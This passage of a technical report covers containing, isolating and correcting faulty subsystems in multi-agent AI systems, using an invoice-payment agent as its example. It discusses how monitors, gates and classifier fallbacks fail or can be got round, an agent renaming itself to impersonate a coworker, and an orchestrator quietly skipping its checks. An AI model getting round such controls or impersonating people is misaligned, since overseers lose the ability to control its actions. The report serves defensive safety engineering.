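Suppose the firm's reader starts making mistakes after an update on Monday morning, and an alarm leads the operator to quarantine it at three that afternoon. By then it has read 40 invoices. The agent has paid 24 of them, scheduled ten for payment that evening and held back six. Quarantine protects later invoices from the reader's mistakes, but the operator still has to trace everywhere its output from the first 40 went.

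| Where the output went | What to trace | What to stop or revoke |
|---|---|---|
| Completed payments | The amount and account used in each of the 24 | Any repeat or instalment that depends on them |
| Scheduled payments | The ten instructions waiting at the bank | The instructions, before the evening |
| Held invoices | The fields that caused each of the six holds | The hold, if a clerk finds that the invoice is correct |
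| Supplier records | Any account number that another subsystem saved from an invoice | The payer's permission to use that account |
| Memory store | Notes that the orchestrator based on the reader's fields | The other subsystems' access to those notes |
| New subagents | Any subagent whose instructions contain the reader's output | The subagent and the credentials it received |
| The reader's own access | Every copy of its key to the invoice folder | All the copies |

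The firm must deal with the scheduled payments within hours, but a wrong account number in the supplier records might cause no harm until the supplier's next invoice. After tracing and revoking, the firm still has to repair the records, possibly by rolling some of them back, and then check that the agent again pays only what the firm owes. Yang and colleagues found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention or containment.

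An interpreter like CaMeL's could make the tracing much easier. It tags every value with its source, so the operator could look up everything that came from the reader since Monday morning. This works well for amounts and account numbers but less well for free text, because once the orchestrator has read one suspect note, a cautious system has to tag everything the orchestrator writes afterwards. By three o'clock, that could be most of the day's work. If each task starts afresh, as Drexler proposed, the suspect material spreads to later tasks only through what the agent deliberately saves.

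### Isolating part of a single network

Every subsystem discussed so far has a boundary that an operator can close. A region inside a neural network normally has no such boundary, because training spreads most abilities across many weights and the same weights serve many purposes. Some researchers have tried to create one during training, so that developers can later remove a capability by deleting the weights that hold it.

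In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block parts of the gradient depending on the example, so that text about viruses, say, changes mainly the weights set aside for it. If a is the output of some part of the network and m is a number between 0 and 1, the method replaces a with

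m·a + (1 − m)·a

This still equals a, so the network computes the same result as before. But training treats the second term as a constant, so only the fraction m of the gradient passes back through that part. With m = 0, the example can't change the weights behind that part through this path.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a language model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed the gradients for 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small region in each of the first eight layers, and deleted those regions after training. They then measured the model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts text less well. At first, the deletion raised the loss more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69).

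They then briefly retrained the model on general text and then on two virology documents to see how easily the knowledge would return. Afterwards, the loss on virology text was still 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 on general text. The gap was almost as large when they excluded the 20 routed words. This suggests that the region had also absorbed related knowledge that nobody had labelled, which matters because developers can rarely label every dangerous document.

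One of their experiments separated behaviours instead of knowledge. A small network learned to move to two kinds of square on a five-by-five grid, one wanted and one unwanted, using a separate module for each. The researchers could then steer it to the wanted squares by relying on the module for those squares. When supervisors could identify 5 per cent of the squares, this worked about as well as other methods with six times as much supervision. This is the closest of these results to cutting off a part that behaves worryingly, but a small network on a toy grid is very different from a deployed agent.

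Later work applied the idea to language models built for the purpose. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used models of 64 million and 254 million weights and removed harmless knowledge, such as Spanish, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, so the paper used loss as its measure instead. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds several small modules to each layer of a network and trains each module on one labelled kind of data. A developer can then switch on different modules for different users without training a new model for each.

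These methods require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead start with a finished mixture-of-experts model, whose regions look like modules but have no assigned roles. They copy the experts that hazardous text activates more than general text does. Further training on hazardous text changes only the copies, while training on general text changes only the original experts, with the copies switched off. The routing system learns to send hazardous text to the copies, and the developers delete the copies before release. Some hazardous knowledge remains in the rest of the network, so they also apply a light clean-up.

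In one model, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points, while accuracy on a broad test of academic knowledge changed by less than three. Jin and colleagues then continued ordinary training to see whether the hazardous knowledge would return.

| Version of the model | Hazardous biology score before further training | After further training |
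|---|---|---|
| Experts deleted and remainder cleaned up | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Best competing removal method | 44.1% | 78.3% |

The original model scored 83.2 per cent, so the competing method lost most of its effect, while deleting the experts remained mostly effective. This is good evidence that developers can confine some knowledge well enough to remove it from a capable model, but weaker evidence that the removal would withstand a deliberate attempt to restore that knowledge. An attacker may also not need to restore it, since *Beyond Data Filtering* acknowledges that they can put the missing information in the prompt.

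The main limitation for an operator is that developers have to choose the capability and label examples of it before they run the special training. If an alarm reveals an unexpected behaviour in a deployed model, the operator probably can't stop it by deleting a set of weights. The operator can limit the model's tools and messages from outside, or withdraw the whole model and every subsystem that runs on it.

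## What the hierarchy does when a branch or the top fails

When an operator withdraws a faulty subsystem, the fifth premise requires the rest of the agent to keep working without it. Whether the agent can do so depends partly on how its parts connect. One experiment found that hierarchies lose the least when an agent is faulty, but a much larger one from October 2026 found that they lose almost everything when a message is faulty. The two results are compatible because the experiments used different faults and very different hierarchies. Neither tested the hardest case, in which the orchestrator fails.

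### Three ways to connect the same agents

Suppose three subsystems, a reader, a checker and a payer, handle an invoice. In a sequential (or linear) arrangement, the reader sends the fields it extracts to the checker, the checker sends its verdict to the payer, and nothing is sent back. In a flat arrangement, all three exchange messages directly and none is in charge, so the payer can query the reader about a smudged total. In a hierarchical arrangement, each reports to an orchestrator, which decides what happens next.

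If the checker stops working, the sequential agent stops too. In the flat arrangement, the reader and the payer can still reach each other, so work may continue without a check. The orchestrator in the hierarchy can hold the invoice until the checker works again, if its instructions cover that case. For a firm that worries about wrong payments, the arrangement that finishes the most work isn't necessarily the best one.

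### One bad agent in each team

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one bad agent into each of six teams, two for each of three arrangements. The teams wrote code, solved trick arithmetic problems, translated, and judged which of two answers was better. The work began in 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the exact figures are out of date.

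The researchers made agents faulty in two ways. In one, a language model rewrote an agent's role description so that it kept doing its job but introduced errors that were hard to notice. In the other, a program intercepted the agent's messages and replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. The other agents received no notice of the changes. Performance fell by 23.7 per cent in the linear teams, 10.5 per cent in the flat ones and 5.5 per cent in the hierarchical ones.

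Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' advantage to a higher-level agent that receives several answers to the same question. In one of their teams, two debaters argue and a judge gives the final answer. Suppose three invoice readers each get 90 per cent of difficult totals right, their errors are independent, and the orchestrator takes the majority answer. It will be right 97.2 per cent of the time. If one reader then starts to get every total wrong, the majority will still be right 81 per cent of the time, whenever the other two are both right, while an agent that relied on the bad reader alone would always be wrong. The benefit would be smaller if the readers ran on the same model, since they would tend to make the same mistakes.

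The comparison may make the hierarchies look more resilient than they are. One linear team and one flat team did only the coding task, where bad agents caused the largest loss (22.6 per cent on average), while both hierarchical teams did all four tasks. The bad agent in the hierarchies was always a debater or a problem-solver, never the agent that gave the final verdict, so the experiment shows only that a hierarchy can tolerate a bad subordinate.

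A smaller test suggests that a faulty superior does more harm than a faulty subordinate. Huang and colleagues compared a fault in the agent that hands out the work with a fault in the agent that receives it, in one linear and one flat team. On the coding task, the linear team scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder. The flat team scored 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent following them was.

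### Twenty-nine thousand runs with broken messages

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced faults into the messages between agents without changing the agents themselves. The study covers more than 29,000 runs of 100 tasks, including online shopping, software repair and office work, with three recent open-weight models. A program between the agents dropped a message, delivered it too late, removed part of it, changed its meaning or replaced it with an old one. The fault reached its target in 15,882 runs of the main experiment.

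The flat arrangement still succeeded in 53.0 per cent of these runs, the sequential arrangement in 3.3 per cent and the hierarchical one in 3.2 per cent. But these names refer to different designs here than in the earlier experiment.

| Arrangement | Design in Huang and colleagues | Performance lost | Design in Zhou and colleagues | Success despite faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or sequential | A one-way chain, such as analyst, coder, tester | 23.7% | Planner, worker, verifier, final decision-maker | 3.3% |
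| Flat | Agents exchange messages both ways | 10.5% | The same chain, plus a direct line from the worker to the decision-maker | 53.0% |
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent sees several agents' answers | 5.5% | One supervisor and one worker | 3.2% |

The hierarchy in the 2026 study is about the smallest possible. Its supervisor receives only one answer, and the worker's evidence can reach it by only one route. The flat design has a second, direct route. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment occurred when the worker handed over its evidence, and the direct route carried a clean copy past the fault. When the handover message was lost completely, the flat design succeeded about 66.5 percentage points more often than the other two designs. The difference was less than one point when the fault occurred before the two routes divided.

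Scoring was also strict, since on some tasks a correct answer could count as a failure if the run lacked the supporting evidence. The 3.2 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how often real hierarchies survive a bad connection. The experiment is much better evidence that a second route helps. A hierarchy could have a second route too, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test one that did.

Letting a worker look again can serve the same purpose. On online shop administration tasks, the sequential and hierarchical agents often recovered when a web request's result went missing, because the worker was still browsing. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 such runs with one model. In 82 of them, the worker later received another copy of the table it needed, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without another copy failed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a related experiment,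 MAS-FIRE, in which designs with feedback loops neutralised over 40 per cent of the faults that made a one-way pipeline collapse.

Having several agents answer the same question protects against a bad agent, and having several routes for a message protects against a broken message. Arranging the agents in a tree guarantees neither. The invoice agent has one reader, one checker and one payer, each with a different job, so its orchestrator has no other answer to use when the reader is wrong. It resembles the supervisor with one worker more than the judge with two debaters. A firm that wants the judge's advantage has to add a second reader. To create a second route, it could have the bank send its statement straight to a clerk as well as through the payer.

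### Failures that gave no signal

Some faults caused an obvious breakdown, while others let the agent carry on and fail later. Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records for 8,335 failed runs, and 20.7 per cent of these gave no immediate signal. The share was 76.2 per cent when part of a message was missing and 26.3 per cent when its meaning had changed. When the worker's evidence never arrived or missed its deadline, every failure gave an immediate signal.

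For the invoice agent, a missing message is therefore safer than a shortened one. Suppose the supplier and order number match but the price doesn't, and the last line of the checker's report gets lost. The orchestrator receives a report of two matches and no differences, so it pays the invoice. If the whole report had been lost, the orchestrator would still be waiting for it.

Orchestrators can cause silent failures without any communication fault. *OrchestraBench* (2026) points out that a task sent to the wrong subagent still produces a plausible answer. A silent failure can also follow a quarantine. If an orchestrator has three subagents researching a company and the operator withdraws the one that reads regulatory news, the final report may look complete unless the orchestrator records what is missing.

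The second route did little to reduce silent failures, which occurred in about 17 per cent of runs in all three arrangements. Because the flat design had far fewer failures overall, silent failures made up 51.6 per cent of its total, compared with 18.1 per cent in the hierarchical design. A firm that adds routes and then counts only visible failures will overestimate how much safer its agent has become.

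### What each protection recovered

In a further 1,098 runs, Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection. The first resends a request that got no response and ignores duplicates, so the action isn't performed twice. The second checks whether a message contains the evidence the task requires and, if it doesn't, fetches the evidence again. Of the 106 failures without protection, resending recovered 67.9 per cent and checking the evidence recovered the other 32.1 per cent. Neither method recovered any failure that the other did, so an agent would have needed both to handle both kinds of fault.

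Recovery was complete under the conditions they tested, and it depended on the new evidence arriving intact. In a follow-up, they exposed a growing share of the messages to a fault that corrupts evidence. Each figure below is out of 18 runs.

| What the fault reaches | Sequential | Sequential, protected | Flat | Flat, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first handover of evidence | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
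| That handover and every redelivery | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Every route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Resending corrupted evidence doesn't help, because the copy contains the same error. The invoice agent's orchestrator should therefore ask the checker to look up the order again instead of repeating its last message. A second route doesn't remove the need for the check either. In one set of flat runs, every run succeeded, but in 97.2 per cent of them an agent had accepted wrong evidence. The check removed these errors too. It added little overhead when nothing was wrong, because the agent fetched evidence again only after a message had failed the check.

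Switching to the flat design rescued between 19.3 and 27.0 per cent of the failed runs, while changing the model rescued only between 0.2 and 4.5 per cent, because even a better model can't use information it never receives.

### Why the orchestrator is the hard case

A firm can give the invoice agent a second reader and a second route for its evidence. The orchestrator is harder to protect because it has the most information and authority and does the widest range of work.

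*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a 2026 survey, separates an orchestrator's work into five decisions: whether to start subagents, which one gets each task, what to tell them, how to combine their results, and when to stop. None of the works it surveys covers all five, and none explicitly trains an orchestrator to know when to stop. Training an orchestrator can also fail in ways that training an agent for a narrow role can't. The orchestrator may learn never to start a subagent, or to give nearly every task to one that is slightly better than the rest.

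The orchestrator is correspondingly hard to test alone. A developer can replay the invoice reader's inputs, but the orchestrator's next input depends on what it has just done. Ten decisions with four options each give about a million possible sequences (4^10), and the subsystems may respond differently in each. Developers may also deploy an orchestrator with a larger team than it had in training. According to the survey, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, learned to direct up to 100 subagents, while its successor's stated limit in use is 300.

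Several studies trace many failures to the top of the hierarchy. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) analysed failed runs from four kinds of agent, including research assistants and coding agents, and found that the runs usually failed because the orchestrator lost its overview of a long plan, rather than because the agents lacked capable tools. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) found a typical failure in teams with a central agent, in which that agent's standard for checking work gradually drifts away from what its subagents are doing.

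*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies 1,379 of 1,702 traces with coordination failures as "moderator or hierarchy failure". The category is broad and includes 856 traces in which the group drifted or kept changing its mind, which may not have been the moderator's fault. The moderator's failure is clearer in the 219 traces where the final step produced a wrong answer even though the agents had supplied useful signals.

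Removing a faulty orchestrator is also harder than removing a faulty reader. A clerk can type in the fields if the operator isolates the reader, but isolating the orchestrator leaves the reader, checker and payer without work, even though all three are sound. Leaving a faulty orchestrator connected is dangerous because it can send the payer any amount. An orchestrator that can also create subagents and choose their connections has even more power. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) warns that an attacker could manipulate such an agent into connecting a public chatbot to a sensitive database.

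The same paper notes that centralisation also has a benefit, because a central agent can inspect everything that passes through it. Huang and colleagues tested something similar by adding an inspector that read and corrected every message, and by telling the other agents to challenge one another's work. In one linear team, a bad agent had cut the coding score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two measures together brought it back to 75.0. However, the inspector's own failure would also affect the whole team, because it can rewrite every message.

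### What a designated leader adds

If the top is so hard to secure, a firm might do without one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when several agents share a resource and each serves a different user. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings: a computing budget, a queue for merging code changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. The study compared a single agent that served every user with a team that had one agent per user, and in some settings added a team lead.

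In the computing-budget setting, between four and 16 researchers had more jobs than the overnight budget could cover. Teams without a lead completed work worth 30 per cent of the best possible plan with Claude Opus 5 and 12 per cent with Sonnet 5. A single agent reached 64 per cent with Opus 5 and 32 per cent with Sonnet 5. In larger teams, many agents never did anything. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of 16.

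The lead was an extra agent with no jobs of its own. It improved the result at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. In some runs only the lead could change jobs, and in others it only gave advice, but both versions beat the leaderless team. An advisory lead is attractive for safety because the other agents can still work after the operator disconnects it. However, the lead was instructed to spend the budget where it did the most good and the single agent wasn't, which may explain part of the gain.

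Results from the merge queue suggest that the instructions matter more than the position. In the hardest scenario, four code changes needed the same testing machine, and there was time to test only three.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Team without a lead | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Lead and team know the priorities, and the lead drops the last change | 95% | 96% |
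| No lead, but every agent knows the priorities | 97% | 67% |
| No lead, every agent knows the priorities and that the last change is out | 83% | 95% |

Each percentage is the share of the best plan's value that a team delivered. The last three rows come from only four or five runs each. Still, adding a lead without guidance made both teams worse, and teams without a lead could do about as well as the best-led ones once they had the right information. Naming a chief executive in the prompt also made little difference in Anthropic's game-building experiment.

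In the group orders, agents often placed the order before reading a message with another user's request. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders to see how many would honour the request. Letting only a lead place the order worked about as well as trying again: 47.4 per cent against 45.5 for Opus 5, and 29.4 against 30.3 for Sonnet 5. A small program that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages raised the rate to 73.1 per cent for Opus 5 and 62.3 per cent for Sonnet 5.

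These agents had competing users, unlike the subsystems of an invoice agent, and nobody removed a lead during a run. One case from *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) hints at what might happen. Five agents with a shared forum and no assigned roles tried to locate the source of a simulated groundwater contamination. One of them took charge when the team's best score was 60.3 and organised the others for about five hours. The score was 67.9 by its last post, and the team later reached 73.05 without it. But each agent could do the whole task, unlike the invoice agent's reader and payer. Such leaders also appeared in only five of the 149 runs in which agents often gave one another instructions.

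### Who supervises the supervisor

If the firm adds a second AI agent to watch the orchestrator, that agent can see and stop everything, so it also needs testing and, by the same reasoning, its own supervisor. Adding more levels doesn't solve the problem, because nobody ever watches the agent at the top.

One option is to put an ordinary program at the top. The invoice agent's work hardly varies, so a short script could open the inbox, call the reader, pass the fields to the checker and call the payer after a match. Engineers can read that script line by line and test it thoroughly. But the script is less flexible and can't handle, for example, an email from a supplier who wants to split a payment in two.

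The firm can keep an AI orchestrator for such cases if the orchestrator only proposes actions and a program enforces limits that the orchestrator can't change, such as a list of permitted accounts and a maximum daily total. The 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Martin described worked somewhat like this, with a lead agent assigning the work and a separate grader checking the proofs.

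*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) proposes a more ambitious supervisor. It separates the agent's ordinary work from a control layer that monitors for signs of failure, estimates the cause, tries a repair within a fixed budget and checks whether the work can safely continue. A simple program can enforce the budget, but estimating the cause takes judgement, and if a language model supplies that judgement, the regress starts again there.

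A second safeguard is to have a person approve a few important actions. At 10,000 invoices a day and a minute each, approving every payment would take 167 hours of clerks' time a day, while approving only the 100 largest would take under two hours. The orchestrator could still make many small wrong payments, by mistake or on purpose, so the firm also needs the daily limit. The clerk must also see the original invoice and order, because the orchestrator's summary may leave out the detail that shows a payment is wrong.

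The third reply is to add a second orchestrator. A spare can take over if the first one crashes, though it may pick up mistakes from the first one's notes. Running both at once and acting only when they agree gives better protection against a bad decision, as long as they don't share the weakness that caused it. This setup also needs a program to compare their proposals and a payer that ignores duplicate requests, or the furniture supplier could be paid twice.

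All three replies work best when someone can specify the dangerous actions in advance, such as a payment to an unknown account, which is easy to block. But an orchestrator that steadily favours one supplier's invoices over another's, or stops sending difficult invoices to the checker, may never do anything that a limit forbids or a clerk has to approve.

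## Correction: repairing, replacing and falling back

After an operator isolates a faulty subsystem, its work still has to be done. The last part of the fifth premise is that the operator can correct the subsystem while the rest of the agent keeps running. This is most credible where a simpler substitute can take over before any harm occurs. Repair and replacement are riskier because a subsystem that does better in its own tests can make the whole agent worse. Correction also can't reliably recover money already sent to a stranger.

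### What each correction takes for granted

Suppose the invoice reader has started to return wrong totals. The operator has four options.

| Correction | What the operator does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Starts the same reader again from an earlier state | The fault lies in what the session accumulated, and a sound earlier state exists |
| Repair | Changes the reader's prompt, data or training | Someone knows the cause, and the change doesn't create a new fault |
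| Replacement | Installs a different reader with the same interface | The new reader keeps the same contract and lacks the old one's weakness |
| Fallback | Hands the work to a simpler program or a clerk | The substitute is ready, tested and able to take over in time |

A restart is the repair that takes the least effort. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimated how often it would help by having a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs, most of them from the Who&When collection. The model judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the first fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, it judged that the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These estimates come from one model's reading of finished logs, not from actual restarts. The restart point would also have to be early, because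 the median fault occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run, long before anything visibly failed.

A restarted agent may also repeat a payment. Ordinary programs avoid this by attaching a key to each request, so that a second request with the same key is ignored. But a language model may word the request differently the second time, and a key computed from the new wording may not match the first. The invoice agent's payer should therefore check the supplier and invoice number of each request and reject any invoice it has already paid.

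### Undoing what the agent has already done

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a coworker called Alex Turner for a file location. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for an answer. Restoring the agent's memory would have left the account with the wrong name. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the general point that developers can always roll back an agent's context, but only some of the changes it has made outside that context.

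*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent or its operator must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A changed account number in the supplier records meets all three if the firm saved the old number and nobody outside has used the new one. A completed payment fails the second, because the recipient has to agree to return the money. The firm may be able to compensate by deducting the amount from the supplier's next invoice, but not if the payment went to a thief.

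Irreversible tools seem to be common. Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 rated as more than read-only, 115 are rated irreversible. These ratings are drafts and may understate how hard the tools' actions are to undo. When one author reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI's help, he agreed with the draft on 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo.

Restoring an old state can also destroy good work. In one experiment, a person edited a file after the agent had, and restoring the saved copy erased both edits. A merge that removed only the agent's change preserved the person's edit when the two were in separate paragraphs, but it left overlapping edits unresolved. Similarly, if the firm restores Monday's supplier records on Wednesday, it loses every supplier a clerk added on Tuesday.

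Developers therefore have to prepare to undo an action before the agent takes it. In *CoAgent* (2026), a tool normally has three parts: one saves the information needed to reverse the action, one performs it, and one reverses it. Payments and external emails have no reversing part, so the system holds them back until the agents ahead in the queue have finished. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and its working environment together, so that the agent doesn't remember files that no longer exist. SagaLLM, as *POLAR* (2026) describes it, writes a compensating action for each step when it builds the workflow, and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. Rollback mechanisms are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found one of any kind in only 27.

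The simplest way to allow for correcting payments is to delay them. If the payer schedules every payment for the evening, the operator can cancel a wrong one before then.

### A simple controller behind a capable one

A fallback avoids the need for an undo if it takes over early enough. The classic design for this is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that they can't verify. The fast program may rearrange the list but not add, delete or change items. If it finishes on time and a quick check confirms that the list is in order, the system uses its answer. Otherwise the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever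 is wrong with the fast program.

An aircraft's control system can't check its commands in this way, because nobody can tell in a fraction of a second whether a command is the right one. Simplex checks something easier:

1. The capable, untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor works out what state the command could lead to.
3. If the simple, verified controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the command goes through, even though it may not be a good one.
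4. If not, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. For example, a car moving towards a wall at 20 metres per second, with a simple controller that only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared, needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks once a second, the car covers another 20 metres before the next check, so the monitor can let the capable controller continue only while at least 60 metres remain. At 50 metres the car can still stop, but waiting one more second would make a crash certain.

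Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal controller is sophisticated, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Engineers then have to verify that the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller or the switch, that the simple controller always runs in time, and that it works correctly despite the faults they have allowed for.

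*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller can do much less than the capable one. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, Crenshaw (2008) applied Simplex to a laboratory's model cars, which had been colliding because the vision system misjudged where they were. In the new version, the vision system also reported how certain its position estimates were, and a car stopped when its position was uncertain.

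### Why the recoverable region is hard to define for money

The invoice agent's equivalent of stopping is to hold an invoice for a clerk. This is safe for most invoices, but not for an electricity bill on the day before disconnection. The recoverable region is then the set of states in which a clerk could still put everything right, which is much harder to define than a braking distance.

A payment can leave the region in one step, whereas a car approaches a wall gradually. *Task-State Governance* (2026) classifies completed financial settlements as irreversible. Without a delay, every payment is therefore at the edge of the region, and the monitor has no margin for error. Holding payments until the evening creates some margin, and a daily limit caps the damage from a mistake.

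*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers an assistant with access to email and payments. A program can enforce a daily limit per recipient, or stop all messages after the user withdraws permission. A rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients depends on what the documents mean, so it needs a judge that recognises personal data, and such a judge makes mistakes. A gate that only approves or blocks actions in advance can't enforce some other rules, such as one requiring a confirmation to eventually follow every payment. The gate can't make the agent confirm a payment it has already made, and blocking the payment would also stop agents that would have confirmed it.

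Sometimes the monitor can't tell which side of the boundary it is on. An email announcing a supplier's new bank account may come from the supplier or from a thief who controls the supplier's mailbox. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that applies to any gate in this position:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the probability that the gate allows the change when it is unsafe, β is the probability that it refuses the change when it is safe, and δ measures how much the available evidence differs between the two cases, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If the two emails look identical, any gate that accepts 95 per cent of genuine changes, however sophisticated, also accepts at least 95 per cent of the thief's. To do better, the firm can obtain better evidence, for example by telephoning the supplier, or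 choose an action that is safe in both cases, such as holding the change.

Retries also give bad actions more chances to get through. Suppose a gate allows 5 per cent of bad actions, and a model proposes a different bad action each time the gate refuses one. If the gate's errors are independent, the probability that a bad action gets through is 40 per cent within ten attempts (1 − 0.95^10) and 92 per cent within 50. Wan and colleagues propose that the gate decide the whole set of permitted actions in advance, so that the set is unlikely to contain any bad action. The payer's list of supplier accounts works this way.

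Such a gate makes correction much easier. The bound on unsafe behaviour doesn't depend on which model makes the proposals, so the operator can retrain or replace the model without repeating the safety argument. This holds only if the model has no other route to the bank, the fallback is sound, and the gate never relaxes its check because the model's reported confidence is high. The proof covers only one gate, and a large hierarchy may have many.

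### What an agent does after a block

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (July 2026) called the adaptation of ideas like Simplex to language-model agents an open question. Blocking an action is easier than completing the task safely afterwards. In the customer-service experiment described earlier, from *The Verifier Tax* by Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), a verifier blocked most forbidden actions, but few tasks ended safely and correctly. After a block, the better of the two small models completed at most 21 per cent of its tasks, and the rate was close to zero in the harder shop tasks. The verifier was the same model as the agent, with a different prompt. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the last one anyway to keep the conversation moving. Simplex would instead hand over to the fallback.

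*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan with branches for different outcomes before it acts. An automated prover checks that each tool call is valid, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the company's policy. A monitor checks each call again during the run. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan and looks for another route.

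On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria's agents never broke a formalised rule. The design nearly guarantees this, since the monitor enforces the same rules that the study uses to count violations, and the researchers corrected some of the rules while auditing the results. The success rates are more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, the system completed 90.4 per cent of the shop tasks, compared with 53.5 per cent for the same model without a guard. On a set of long office and file tasks, however, the guard lowered the completion rate from 30.2 to 18.6 per cent, although the unguarded model completed only 11.6 per cent of the tasks without breaking a rule.

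Soteria also provides some evidence for building from parts. When the planner could call ready-made plans for standard procedures such as a cancellation, 65 of 68 plans passed the prover, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write everything as a single plan. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that simple checks can also raise the success rate when they block an action that would have silently corrupted the records and made the task impossible to finish.

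### Claude Fable 5's fallback

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with the fallback described earlier, which passes a request to Claude Opus 4.8 when a classifier detects possible misuse. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). At launch, the fallback took over in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, because Anthropic chose overly broad safeguards over delaying the release.

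The launch announcement doesn't report how many of the diverted requests are harmless, but it could be nearly all of them. If 50 sessions in 1,000 involve a fallback and one in 1,000 involves misuse, at least 49 of those 50 sessions are harmless. Even if misuse were ten times as common, at least 40 of the 50 would be harmless. Anthropic can tolerate this because each false alarm does little harm. The user gets a somewhat weaker answer and a notice, whereas an outright refusal would have given them no answer.

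Unlike the backup controller in Simplex, Opus 4.8 is neither simple nor verified. It is the safer choice only because it is less capable in the areas where Anthropic fears misuse. The switch is also a learned classifier, which an attacker can try to fool. More than 1,000 hours of attempts in a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (a general method of getting past the safeguards), though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. The timing is the same as in Simplex, since the classifier stops Fable 5 before it responds to the request.

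A fallback that works well can hide the fault that triggered it. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP01 Design modular, fault-tolerant agentic reasoning components* recommends automatic cutoffs that activate a fallback when a stage's error rate rises. It also recommends logging which version produced each answer. Without the log, a firm could use its backup reader for months and blame its suppliers for the poorer results.

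### When a better reader makes a worse agent

The firm will eventually want to repair or replace its faulty reader. Suppose the old reader leaves fields blank on 5 per cent of invoices, and the checker catches every blank. The new reader makes mistakes on only 2 per cent, but its mistakes are plausible values, and the checker misses half of them.

| Per 10,000 invoices | Old reader | New reader |
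|---|---|---|
| Faulty results | 500 blanks | 200 plausible errors |
| Caught and sent to a clerk | 500 | 100 |
| Undetected | 0 | 100 |

The reader has improved from 95 to 98 per cent correct, but the agent's undetected errors have risen from 0 to 1 per cent. Clerks make 400 fewer checks, which saves the firm €200 at a minute per check and €30 an hour. The change therefore pays only if an undetected error costs less than €2 on average.

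In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) call it a self-defeating improvement when one model in a system gets better on its own test but a model that depends on it gets worse, even after developers have retrained the dependent model. They found real cases in a system that detects cars and pedestrians using a pair of cameras. One model estimates distance from how far each point shifts between the two images, and two others use its output to find the cars and the pedestrians.

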